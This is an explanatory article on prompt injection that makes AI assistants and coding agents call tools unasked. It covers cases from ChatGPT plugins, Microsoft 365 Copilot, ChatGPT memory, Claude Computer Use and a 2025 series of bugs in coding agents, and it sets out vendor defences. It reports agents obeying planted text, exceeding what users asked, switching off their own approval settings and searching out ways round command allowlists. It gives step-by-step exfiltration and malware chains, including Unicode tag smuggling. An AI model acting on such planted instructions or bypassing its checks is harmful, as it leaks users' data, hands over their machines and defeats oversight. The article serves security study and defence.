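# Automatic tool invocation through prompt injection in AI assistants

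## How text in a web page or email can make an assistant use its tools

In automatic tool invocation through prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something an AI assistant will read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The assistant then uses one of its tools as instructed, although the user neither asked for this nor approved it. A tool is any function the assistant can call, such as a mail search, a browser, a store of memories about the user or a command line. Vendors have also called tools plugins, extensions or actions. The harm depends on the tool. An unwanted flight search wastes a little time, but if the assistant has access to a mailbox, the attacker can make it read the user's mail.

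Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, has documented the attack since 2023, first in OpenAI's ChatGPT and later in Google Gemini, Microsoft 365 Copilot and various coding agents. New products are still vulnerable to it. Microsoft (2026) described a web page that could start programs the attacker chose on a developer's computer as soon as a browsing agent there opened the page.

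### The tool loop

A large language model, the component at the centre of an assistant, takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a mailbox. The software around it does that, in a loop that OpenAI's *Function calling*, the company's guide for developers, divides into five steps:

1. The application sends the model a request, together with a list of tools it could call.
2. The model returns a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and gives its inputs.
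3. The application runs code with those inputs.
4. The application sends the tool's output back to the model in another request.
5. The model returns a final answer, or more tool calls, in which case the loop goes round again.

A model's context is all the text available to it when it writes. Suppose a user has connected a mailbox to an assistant and asks it to summarise a web page. The context starts with the developer's instructions, a description of each tool and the user's request. The model writes a call to the browser tool with the page's address, and the software fetches the page and adds its text to the context. The context now contains whatever the page's owner chose to write, along with everything already there. The model uses all of this text to produce either a summary or another tool call.

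If a web page contains an instruction to search the mailbox, the model may respond by calling the mail tool. The user has enabled that tool, and the call reaches the software the same way a legitimate one does. OpenAI recommends a "strict mode" that makes calls fit the format the developer declared, but a request for the latest email fits that format whether the user or a stranger's web page prompted it. The software runs the call with the user's access. The email then enters the context alongside the planted instructions, and the model can use it in a further call.

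*SoK* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, gives two preconditions for tool misuse, and any useful assistant meets both: the assistant has the tool, and the model controls the tool's parameters.

### Why planted text can work as an instruction

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) named the technique indirect prompt injection. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. The paper pointed out that an assistant that retrieves documents also takes in text from people who have no access to the assistant, and compared processing such text to running arbitrary code. An attacker can leave the text on a public page for a search to find, or email it to someone whose assistant handles their mail. Instructions hidden from the human reader of a web page still affected Microsoft's Bing Chat when it ran in a browser sidebar with the page open.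 A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The researchers tested their attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and applications they had built on GPT-4, and showed that retrieved text could control whether and how an application called other services.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a form field and the database executes it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so the database can never interpret the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection has no equivalent fix. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens so far,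 and it has no separate channel for instructions. For that reason, David C thinks developers may never fully mitigate prompt injection.

Developers label the parts of a context. In OpenAI's interface, for example, a developer can put a tool's output in a message with the role "tool", separate from the user's messages, and OpenAI trains its models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. This training can make a model obey planted text less often, but it does not guarantee that the model will ignore it. The model processes the label and the planted text in the same pass, and whether it follows the label depends on tendencies it learned in training.

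### Confused deputies and forged requests

Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a "confused deputy". *The Confused Deputy*, a short 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the timesharing company Tymshare. The operators had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to replace the billing records with debugging output.

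Hardy argued that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and could not specify which it was using for a given write. The term "confused deputy" now means a program that holds one party's authority and is tricked by another into using it. Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to use it, so that nobody can direct the program to a file without having the right to use it.

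A web page read by an AI assistant is like Tymshare's troublesome user. It supplies the name of a target, while the permission comes from the account that the assistant's owner has connected. Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here because a model draws on everything in its context at once and cannot reliably attribute a given call to the user or to the page. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of a given party while it processes that party's text.

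The browser is the best-known confused deputy on the web. In cross-site request forgery (CSRF), a malicious page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor has logged in. *Cross-Site Request Forgery (CSRF)*, a page from the web security foundation OWASP, gives the example of an invisible image whose address is a request to a bank to transfer money. When the browser tries to load the image, it automatically attaches the visitor's login cookie, so the bank cannot tell the forged request from a real one. Rehberger used the name "cross-plugin request forgery" for the equivalent in ChatGPT, in which text that arrives through one plugin causes a call to another, which acts with the user's login.

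OWASP explains that CSRF targets requests that change something, such as a password or a bank balance, because the response to a forged request goes to the victim's browser and the attacker never sees it. A forged request that only reads data gains the attacker nothing. In Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, Rehberger stresses that this protection disappears with an assistant. The response to a forged call enters the context, which already contains the attacker's instructions, and the assistant has several ways to send data onward. A read-only tool is therefore also dangerous if something else in the session can send out what it reads.

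The standard web defence against forged requests is also less effective here. Sites put a secret one-time value in each form, which a page from another site cannot read. But an assistant's forged calls come from the same software as its genuine ones, and that software would attach the secret to both.

### The ChatGPT plugin attacks of 2023

OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT in March 2023. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024) describes how they worked. An outside developer ran the plugin as a service on its own server and wrote a description of it in ordinary language. Once a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT loaded that description into the model's context. The model chose a plugin by its description, filled in the parameters, made the request and interpreted the plugin's reply.

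The Decoder's *ChatGPT could quickly become the weak link in cybersecurity* quoted Willison's warning that tools turn prompt injection "from a curiosity to a genuinely dangerous vulnerability". His example was an assistant that searches, summarises and answers email. Someone sends its owner a message telling the assistant to forward the three most interesting recent emails to a stranger, then delete those emails and the message itself.

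Rehberger first saw the problem in a harmless form. Embrace the Red's *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* describes how he had ChatGPT open a web page that contained instructions to search for flights with the travel company Expedia's plugin. ChatGPT called the plugin and ran the search without any further action from him. This used only some time and tokens, but it showed that one plugin's output could trigger another plugin, and Rehberger then looked for a more powerful one.

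He found Zapier, a service that automates work across other applications. Its plugin used OAuth, a standard by which a user lets one service act in an account at another without handing over the password, and through it ChatGPT could read the user's mail, Google Drive and Slack. The other half of the attack was WebPilot, a plugin that fetches web pages. On 19 May 2023 Rehberger announced a working demonstration, which ran as follows:

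1. The attacker puts instructions on a web page.
2. The victim has ChatGPT open the page through WebPilot.
3. WebPilot returns the text of the page, and ChatGPT starts to follow the instructions in it.
4. ChatGPT calls Zapier for the user's latest email, summarises it in 20 words and encodes the summary in a form that fits inside a web address.
5. ChatGPT appends the encoded summary to an address on the attacker's server.
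6. ChatGPT calls WebPilot again to open that address, and the request delivers the summary to the attacker.

WebPilot fetched the attacker's web page and contacted the attacker's server, but it had no access to the user's email. Zapier's plugin had that access and did not need to contact the page or the server. ChatGPT connected the two by passing text from one plugin's output to the other's input, as OpenAI had designed it to do, and neither plugin had to malfunction. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, noted that ChatGPT described the theft on screen, announcing that it would proceed "as per the instructions" and then listing the steps. A user who was watching could have read this, but the process did not stop for a reply.

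The demonstration exposed only twenty words of one email, but Thacker (2023), writing about it at the time, pointed out that anyone who can read a person's email can take over most of that person's other accounts.

The planted text was short and plain. It opened with a line to attract the model's attention, then told ChatGPT to skip its normal summary of the page, display a message that the injection had succeeded, and carry out the email task. It ended with a line telling the model that it need not ask for permission, which Rehberger included because ChatGPT sometimes asked for confirmation before acting. Embrace the Red adds that the attacker need not own the page, since anyone who controls some of the data on it can plant such text.

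The approval steps that companies later tried can hold against prompt injection only if they are built into the software that runs the tool call. When a model asks "shall I go ahead?", it generates that question from its context, and an attacker who can write to the context can stop it from asking. Text on a web page can't switch off a check in the software.

### How Zapier and OpenAI responded

Zapier quickly added a confirmation step that required authentication. Embrace the Red explains that a simple "click to approve" link in the chat would have offered no protection, because the attacker could have instructed ChatGPT to open that link too. The model cannot complete an approval that requires the user's own login unless the assistant also has that login.

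OpenAI left the matter largely to plugin developers. It later added a rule to its published criteria that it would reject plugins that did not ask the user to confirm before taking an action. In Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger tested whether the company applied the rule. The store then held 445 approved plugins, of which 51 used OAuth and so probably acted in users' accounts. He sampled a few of these over some weeks and found more that were open to request forgery. The sample was too informal to give a rate, but it showed that vulnerable plugins were passing review. Iqbal and colleagues, who examined the store in June and July 2023, also doubted that OpenAI fully enforced its restrictions.

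One of the plugins Rehberger found was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, the site where programmers keep their source code. In his demonstration, a web page caused the plugin to make all of a user's private repositories public. He had by then contacted OpenAI about problems of this kind at least four times, with little result. An accident seems to have led to the plugin's removal. A Reddit user reported that ChatGPT had unexpectedly created a GitHub issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs) while Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin were enabled, apparently with no attacker involved. The report reached the front page of the forum Hacker News. A few hours later, according to Embrace the Red, OpenAI took the plugin down for failing to require user confirmation, but left other vulnerable plugins up.

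Even if OpenAI had fully enforced its confirmation requirement, a gap would have remained, because the rule covered only requests "that might alter user data", as Iqbal and colleagues report it. CSRF defences on the web make the same distinction between changing data and reading it, but it suits assistants poorly because they can leak data without changing any. The rule would cover making a repository public, but not fetching the latest email and then opening a web address, which alters nothing in the user's account. The theft through Zapier could therefore have complied with the rule without the user being asked to confirm it.

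An OpenAI spokeswoman told a journalist that the company had "implemented a fix to block these attacks in ChatGPT", in a story available from ProgramBusiness as *With AI, Hackers Can Simply Talk Computers Into Misbehaving*. The fix was at best partial. By 2024 OpenAI had replaced plugins with custom versions of ChatGPT. Developers could mark the "actions" of these versions as consequential, which made the software ask the user before running them. In Embrace the Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT*, Rehberger considered this a real mitigation. He also found that his older demonstrations no longer worked when ChatGPT browsed the web, but that minor changes of wording let web pages call its built-in tools again, including the image generator and the memory store.

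### The AI kill chain and the lethal trifecta

In August 2025 Rehberger set out to publish one report a day on vulnerabilities in AI products, most of them coding agents. He kept finding the same pattern, which he named the AI kill chain. In Embrace the Red's *AI Kill Chain in Action*, he describes it as running from prompt injection through a confused deputy to automatic tool invocation. The conference paper *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026) formalises the pattern from more than two dozen vulnerabilities across several vendors.

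Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", writes in *The Summer of Johann* (2025) that the idea was inspired by his own "lethal trifecta". Two months earlier, he had proposed that users watch for this combination, which *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) defines as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that combines all three. Willison addressed the warning chiefly to people who assemble their own set of tools, because a vendor can fix a leak in its own product but can't control what a user connects to it.

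The trifecta lists what a system can do, so a user can check for it before any attack has happened. The kill chain describes the steps of an attack, and the last step depends on how the software handles a call once the model has written it. The Zapier theft fits both. The Expedia search fits only the kill chain, because a page triggered a tool without approval but no private data was at stake. An assistant that has all three parts of the trifecta but asks for approval before each call fits only the trifecta, unless someone approves the wrong call or an attacker bypasses the approval step. The trifecta alone also applies when data leaves without a tool call, for instance in the address of an image that the chat window displays.

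Willison has since acknowledged that his formula covers only data theft, not the other damage an agent with tools can do, such as deleting files or spending money. He prefers the "Agents Rule of Two" in this respect, a guideline from Meta that adds "changing state" to the properties a designer has to count.

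## How injected calls read private data and send it out

The Zapier theft required the user to have installed two particular plugins, but Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for businesses, has similar abilities built in. It can search a user's mail, chats and documents, and anyone who knows the user's email address can add to what it searches by sending an email. In 2024 Rehberger used this to make Copilot search a mailbox for login codes and prepare them to be sent to his server.

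### The Copilot attack of 2024

Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes the attack, which ran as follows:

1. The attacker emails the victim, or shares a document with them, and includes instructions in the text.
2. The victim asks Copilot about the email or document, for instance for its key points.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and searches the victim's mailbox for another message.
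4. Copilot writes a link to the attacker's server and adds the text of that message to the address in invisible characters.
5. The victim clicks the link.
6. The browser sends the whole address to the server, where the attacker decodes the message.

Of the victim's two actions, only the click requires persuasion, because asking Copilot about a document is ordinary use of the product. Copilot ran the search in step 3 without the victim requesting or approving it, which surprised Rehberger more than the injection did. He had already shown that a Word document could make Copilot pose as a scammer, but that only corrupted its answers. With the search, planted text could make Copilot load any email the victim could read into its context.

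Rehberger needed the click because Microsoft had blocked a method that worked without one. In 2023 he had found that Bing Chat would display images from any site. Browsers load images automatically, so an image address containing private text leaks that text as soon as the chat window displays the answer. Microsoft stopped this in May of that year with a content security policy, which lists the sites a page may load content from. Such a policy on images does not stop a user from following a link.

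A link with a login code in plain view might deter the victim from clicking, so Rehberger hid the code with a technique called ASCII smuggling. Unicode, the standard that gives every text character a number, contains a "Tags" block that duplicates the letters, digits and punctuation of the older ASCII standard. Each duplicate's number is the original's plus E0000 in hexadecimal, so capital A is 41 and its duplicate is E0041. According to Microsoft, the block was meant for marking a text's language and is now largely deprecated, and most fonts and interfaces don't display its characters. A program can still read them and recover the message by subtracting E0000 from each number. Rehberger's planted text included a worked example of the encoding for the model to imitate.

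Attackers can also use Unicode tag characters to write instructions in an email that are invisible to its human reader. Microsoft recommends removing these characters before text reaches an assistant. This has little effect on ordinary mail, where the only routine use Microsoft found was in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales.

### A low-severity report

Rehberger reported the encoding to Microsoft on 17 January 2024, and the company closed the report as low severity the next day. He objected that the severity would not be low if the encoding formed part of a longer attack, but got no reply. On 10 February he sent the full chain, which stole sales figures, and Microsoft opened an internal case three days later. In March he showed that the attack could also steal login codes for the messaging service Slack. Microsoft asked for time until the end of May and then needed longer.

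By 2 July the exploit no longer worked. Rehberger presented it at a conference on 24 August and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Exposes User Data Risks*, published his account two days later. He had asked Microsoft how it fixed the flaw, so that other companies could learn from the fix, but the company did not answer. He could observe only that Copilot had stopped displaying links some months earlier.

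A company that rates reports of these flaws one at a time will underrate them, because the damage comes from combining the flaws. The encoding deserves a low rating on its own, since invisible characters do no harm until someone puts a secret in them. An unrequested mail search is also fairly harmless if it only shows users their own mail.

Two years later the same product had another flaw of this kind. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes three weaknesses in Copilot's enterprise search, each of which "might seem manageable" on its own. Together they let an attacker steal emails and files from anyone who clicked one link to Microsoft's own site, because Copilot treated text in the link's address as instructions. Microsoft rated the combination critical.

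### SpAIware and ChatGPT's memory

An injection normally lasts only as long as the conversation it arrives in. In 2024 OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory tool, which saves notes about the user and adds them to the context of later conversations. Rehberger reported in May that a web page could make ChatGPT save false memories. OpenAI closed the ticket, classifying it as a model safety issue rather than a security issue.

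In June he sent a more damaging version, which he called SpAIware. Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)* explains that the user only had to have ChatGPT open the attacker's page once. The page made ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to include an image, which could be invisible, in its replies, with the conversation in the image's address. Each new conversation then began with those instructions in the context, and the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to the attacker.

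OpenAI already had a defence against such images. Since December 2023, ChatGPT's web version had used a function named `url_safe` to check whether an address was safe to display. But the check ran on the user's device, so every app had to include it. The iPhone app lacked it, as did the macOS and Android apps when OpenAI released them in 2024.

OpenAI fixed the image leak in September 2024 with version 1.2024.247, but web pages and documents could still write to memory. Rehberger advised users to review their stored memories regularly. In 2025, Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reported that text planted in places such as blog comments could still insert instructions into ChatGPT's memory. By then OpenAI had a second model read web pages without access to the user's memories, but this did not prevent the attack. The flaw had not been fixed when Tenable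 wrote its advisory.

### Copirate 365

Rehberger returned to Microsoft 365 Copilot in late 2025 and found that both problems applied there. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, the write-up of a 2026 conference talk, describes a demonstration in which the victim opens a Word document shared by an attacker and types only "hi there" to Copilot. Copilot reads the instructions planted in the document, searches the victim's mail for a message about a code, and displays a small web page in the chat. The page loads a font from the attacker's server, with the text of the email in the font's address. When the browser fetches the font, it sends that text to the attacker without a click from the victim.

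Microsoft had tried to prevent this in several ways. Copilot removed image tags from such pages, and a content security policy limited where the browser could load content from. Loading fonts bypassed both defenses. Rehberger had found his ways around the filters by asking Copilot how a page could load outside content. Copilot also showed a page's code by default, and the browser loaded nothing until the user switched to the preview, but Copilot showed the preview when the planted text asked it to.

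By this time Copilot also had a memory tool, which Microsoft had switched on by default for business customers. According to Microsoft's documentation in April 2026, changes to memory were not recorded in the audit log, so administrators could not look them up there when investigating an attack. Rehberger hid instructions in a biography of Albert Einstein and had Copilot summarise it. The summary ended by asking whether the information was helpful. When the user answered yes or no, Copilot saved a memory, which the user could notice from a line in small type reading "Memory updated". Making a tool call wait for a later message is called delayed tool invocation. After that, whenever the user pasted in a password or code, Copilot sent it out through the font.

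Microsoft reported that it had fixed the memory flaws in December 2025. Rehberger had first reported the leak (CVE-2026-24299) on 16 October, but Microsoft did not fix it until 5 March 2026. Rehberger suspects that Microsoft fixed the memory flaws by training the model further and blocking more suspicious content. If so, planted text is less likely to change a user's memories, but Copilot can still write to memory without asking the user.

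### Why vendors concentrate on the exit

Copilot is useful because it reads private data, and much of that data, such as incoming email, is text from strangers. Access to private data and exposure to untrusted text are two parts of the lethal trifecta, and a vendor can't remove either without making the product much less useful. Rehberger considers the third part, external communication, the only one that is "realistically enforceable". Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, agrees that it is by far the easiest of the three to restrict.

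Filters that try to catch planted instructions before the model reads them can miss instructions written to look like ordinary office mail. In 2025 the security company Aim Labs found EchoLeak, an attack on Copilot that began with a single email and needed no click. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that the email got past Microsoft's injection filter because it never mentioned AI and addressed its instructions to the human recipient, and that it then led Copilot to put sensitive data into the address of an image.

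OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) gives another example, an email attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The email looks like a follow-up to a meeting about a company restructuring. Among plausible tasks, it includes a statement that the recipient's assistant is authorised to find an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time. That figure applies to one email and one user request, and the request favoured the attacker because the user asked ChatGPT to read every source about the company's new employee process. A lower success rate would still be a risk, since an attacker can send many emails and needs only one to work.

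OpenAI adds that filters placed in front of an agent usually miss attacks this well developed, because a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. The company therefore looks at both the "source", through which an attacker can influence the system, and the "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. If the software controls the sink, an attack that deceives the model does less damage.

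Checking what the assistant tells the user is a poor way to detect these attacks. *Silent Egress*, a 2026 experiment on a locally run agent that previewed links automatically, found that planted text caused an unwanted network request about 89% of the time. Checks of the agent's visible answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, although the requests were easy to observe on the network.

### Blocking images and filtering links

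The simplest way to stop injected calls from sending data out is to load no outside images. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) reports that Gemini does not display them, and that EchoLeak's method therefore does not apply to it. Gemini also checks links with Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspect ones with a notice. This check works best against sites that already look dangerous, so a data thief may evade it by using a new site with no history.

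Each such rule blocks only one way of sending data out. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* describes an attack in which Gemini opened a web address containing the user's saved information and location. The rules for images and links did not apply to the browsing tool, and Gemini did not ask for confirmation. Google has since blocked this leak too. A rule can also be missing from a related product. SC Media reported that Gemini Enterprise, the business version of Gemini, leaked data through an external image.

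Lists of approved sites have a different weakness, because an approved site may pass data on to other sites. EchoLeak's image address pointed to a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other sites on request, and SearchLeak used Bing's image search in the same way. The browser contacted only Microsoft's server, which then contacted the attacker's. Willison's *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* records similar failures at other companies. Salesforce's list, for example, still contained an expired domain, which the researchers who found it registered themselves.

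### Safe Url

OpenAI has since strengthened the check that its macOS app lacked in 2024 and now calls it Safe Url. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that the company did not rely solely on a list of trusted sites because many reputable sites redirect visitors elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

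Safe Url checks whether the exact address ChatGPT tries to open is in an index of public web addresses. OpenAI builds this index with a crawler that has no access to users' conversations. If the address is in the index, ChatGPT opens it. Otherwise, the software tells the model to find another way or shows the user a warning. An address containing text from a user's private email is very unlikely to be in the index, because the index was built without access to that email.

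The model's choice of which address to open can still leak some information. An attacker with *N* addresses that pass the check can learn up to log₂ *N* bits from each request. A six-digit login code holds about 20 bits, so a handful of requests is enough to leak it, while a long email would take hundreds. Radware's *ZombieAgent* showed that this works in practice. At the time, ChatGPT would open only addresses it had been given, without adding anything to them, so the researchers had it spell out private data by opening prepared addresses in order. OpenAI fixed the flaw in December 2025. Anthropic had closed a comparable gap in Claude's tool for fetching web pages by July 2026.

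The index makes such attacks harder because the attacker's addresses must already be in it. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger calls the defence a significant improvement but points out that anyone with a fairly large website probably has enough indexed addresses already. He suggests stopping an agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. He also worries that some OpenAI developers will not know about the check and leave it out of new features, as happened with the apps in 2024.

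Some evidence suggests that the ChatGPT product now resists these attacks much better than the bare model. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that none of 48 valid attempts to leak a secret from ChatGPT succeeded, while the model leaked up to 100% of the time when the researchers reached it through OpenAI's programming interface. The researchers could not see inside the product and do not attribute the difference to Safe Url or any other mechanism. Zero successes in 48 attempts is also consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%.

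### Lockdown Mode

Users who want stricter protection can turn on Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI launched for organisations in February 2026 and began extending to personal accounts in June. It blocks routes that an injected call could use to send data out. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that in this mode ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. The mode also turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode and file downloads, and stops ChatGPT from showing images found on the web.

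Willison approves of this because the restrictions are fixed in software and do not rely on an AI system that an attacker might also deceive. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. OpenAI considers the mode unnecessary for most users.

OpenAI warns on its help page for Lockdown Mode that the feature does not guarantee against data leaks. It does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In workspaces that an organisation manages, administrators decide which connected apps stay available, and an app can leak data if it lets ChatGPT write something where an attacker can see it. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling such actions, even in apps they trust, unless they can confirm that outsiders will not see the result.

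### Harm without a leak

An attacker can still influence the assistant even if every route for sending data out is blocked. OpenAI acknowledges that under Lockdown Mode, instructions hidden in an uploaded file could still make ChatGPT give a wrong answer. The mode also leaves the memory feature unchanged, so a false memory could keep affecting answers in later conversations. In one demonstration, Radware's researchers altered the medical history stored in ChatGPT's memory, and ChatGPT then gave harmful medical advice. Rehberger was also able to make Copilot delete a user's genuine memories.

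A check on outgoing addresses also cannot catch a harmful action inside the user's own account, such as cancelling a meeting, because the assistant sends nothing to the attacker. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks connected apps from making changes that conflict with its protections. In managed workspaces, whether apps can make such changes depends on which actions the administrator has enabled.

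## Tools that run code and tools supplied by third parties

Planted text can make a calendar tool cancel a meeting but not install software. A command line, however, accepts any command the operating system understands, so one injected call can do whatever the user's account can do, such as deleting files, installing programs or logging in to other machines with stored keys. Security engineers call it remote code execution when an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's computer. Checking the links and images in an answer doesn't help much, because a program started this way opens its own network connections and can keep running after the conversation ends.

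Coding agents usually have access to a command line because programmers want them to run tests and install libraries. An agent that operates a desktop can open a terminal and type commands in it.

### ZombAIs

In October 2024 Anthropic released a beta version of Claude Computer Use, which let its model Claude operate a computer by looking at screenshots, clicking, typing and running commands. A few days later Rehberger tested whether a web page could make it install malware. His first pages tried to have Claude download a program from the command line, and Claude objected that the address was untrusted. According to Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs*, he then wrote a page the way a scammer might write to a person, with one plain sentence asking the computer to download a "Support Tool" and launch it. Claude did the following:

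1. It clicked the link in Firefox and downloaded the program.
2. It could not find the file in the download folder, so it ran a command to search for it.
3. It changed the file's permissions to make it executable.
4. It started the program.

The program connected to Rehberger's server and gave him remote control of the machine. He called such computers "ZombAIs".

Willison (2024) called the attack pretty much the simplest thing that could possibly work. The page's instructions covered only downloading and launching the file. Claude searched for the file and changed its permissions without being told to, as it would have for a legitimate task, so the attacker didn't need to know how the victim's computer was set up.

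Anthropic had warned of this risk. TechRadar's *Claude AI and other systems could be vulnerable* quotes the company's disclaimer, which advised users to "isolate Claude from sensitive data and actions" because of prompt injection. When Rehberger reported the attack, Anthropic closed the report as merely informative because the disclaimer covered it, according to the slides for *Agentic ProbLLMs*. He concluded that customers had to protect themselves.

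The same text worked in 2025 on OpenHands, a coding agent from All Hands AI. Embrace The Red's *ZombAI Exploit with OpenHands* reports that Rehberger changed only the program to be downloaded, and that the user had simply asked the agent to load a website. OpenHands was also vulnerable to a version of ClickFix, a scam in which a web page persuades people to copy a command and run it.

Devin, a coding agent from Cognition, was slightly harder to manipulate. In Embrace The Red's *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, Rehberger had it investigate a GitHub issue that mentioned a support tool. Devin followed the link, downloaded the program and got a "permission denied" error, then made the file executable and tried again. It often stopped the program soon afterwards, but Rehberger's server could collect secrets within milliseconds of the program connecting to it. In another attack,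 which exposed the machine's files to the internet, Devin often refused when all the instructions were on one page, but consistently complied when he split them across two. A model's refusal of an obvious attack is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse a slightly longer one.

### The Month of AI Bugs

The OpenHands and Devin reports were part of the Month of AI Bugs, Rehberger's daily series of August 2025. Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which also cover ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google Jules, Cursor, Amp, Amazon Q Developer, AWS Kiro, Windsurf, Cline and Manus, among others. Rehberger chose the products himself and usually showed that an attack could work without measuring how often it did, so the series can't be used to estimate a success rate or tell which product is safest. It is good evidence that companies working separately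 made the same mistakes, three of which recur.

The first is open network access. Devin, OpenHands and Jules could contact any server, so they could download an attacker's program and then let the attacker control it.

Other products restricted access, but their lists permitted too much. Codex had no internet access by default, but users could switch on a preset list of 71 domains for installing common software. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* points out that the list included azure.com. Anyone can rent a server from Microsoft with an address ending in that name. Rehberger did so, planted instructions in a GitHub issue and took control of the machine on which Codex was running.

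Claude Code had a similar problem with commands. It asked the user before running most of them, but a short list of supposedly harmless ones needed no approval. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* describes how Rehberger gave this list to Claude and asked it to find a way round the restriction. Claude identified four network utilities, including `ping`, which look up the address of a named site. The lookup goes to a server run by the owner of that name, so the owner receives any secret placed in the name. Amazon Q Developer also ran some of the same commands without approval, as well as a file-search command that could start other programs.

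The third mistake was to let agents change their own settings. GitHub Copilot could edit files in a project without approval, including the settings that controlled whether it needed approval. Planted text could therefore make it turn off the approval step and then run commands. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot* explains that this gave an attacker full control of the developer's computer. The researchers Markus Vervier and Ari Marzuk also found the flaw independently. The official record, Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), lists it as CVE-2025-53773 and rates its severity 7.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency CISA noted in the record that it knew of no exploitation at the time. Amp and Kiro had similar flaws, and Rehberger warned that an agent might also change the settings of another agent in the same project.

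Vendors' responses varied widely. The table draws on Rehberger's accounts, including Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, and on AWS's own bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025).

| Product | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Pre-approved commands could leak data | Reported 26 May 2025, fixed 6 June |
| Amazon Q Developer | Pre-approved commands could run programs or leak data | Fixed 17 and 29 July 2025 |
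| Amp | Agent could change its own settings | Fixed promptly after a report in July 2025 |
| AWS Kiro | Agent could change its own settings | Fixed 1 August 2025, for users in "Supervised" mode |
| GitHub Copilot | Agent could change its own settings | Reported 29 June 2025, fixed 12 August |
| ChatGPT Codex | Permitted sites included servers anyone could rent | OpenAI closed the report as "Not Applicable" the same day |
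| OpenHands | Web page could make the agent run malware | Acknowledged, but no fix announced after more than 140 days |
| Devin | Web page could make the agent run malware | Acknowledged, but no answer about a fix after more than 120 days |

Willison suspected that vendors mostly left a flaw open when closing it would have made the product much less useful. The table fits this fairly well. Removing `ping` from a list barely affects users, but a coding agent that can't download and run software loses much of its purpose. Willison (2025) noted that in November 2025 Google also listed code execution through prompt injection in Antigravity, its new coding environment, as a known issue it was working to fix.

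The fixes that vendors did make were fairly robust. Rehberger judged that slight rewording could not bypass them, according to *39C3*, heise online's report on a talk he gave that December.

### From one machine to many, and the attacks of 2026

Rehberger used flaws in Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro to build a prototype virus before the vendors fixed them. In Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper*, planted text in a code repository makes a developer's agent run a program, which copies the text into the developer's other repositories and uploads them to GitHub. When another developer downloads one of these repositories, their agent reads the text too. The text contains a separate instruction for each agent, so it can spread between products. Rehberger made the program ask for approval before it altered each repository, and published his account only after the vendors had fixed all four flaws.

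These attacks still work on newer models and products. In July 2026 Heidy Khlaaf and Boyan Milanov of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, showed that text scattered through an open-source library could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's code when the user had asked only for a security review of the library. The institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that this worked with Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, in modes where an automated check replaces the user's approval. A month earlier, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026), Mozilla's 0DIN team had got Claude Code to run hostile code through ordinary setup steps in a repository with no obvious malware.

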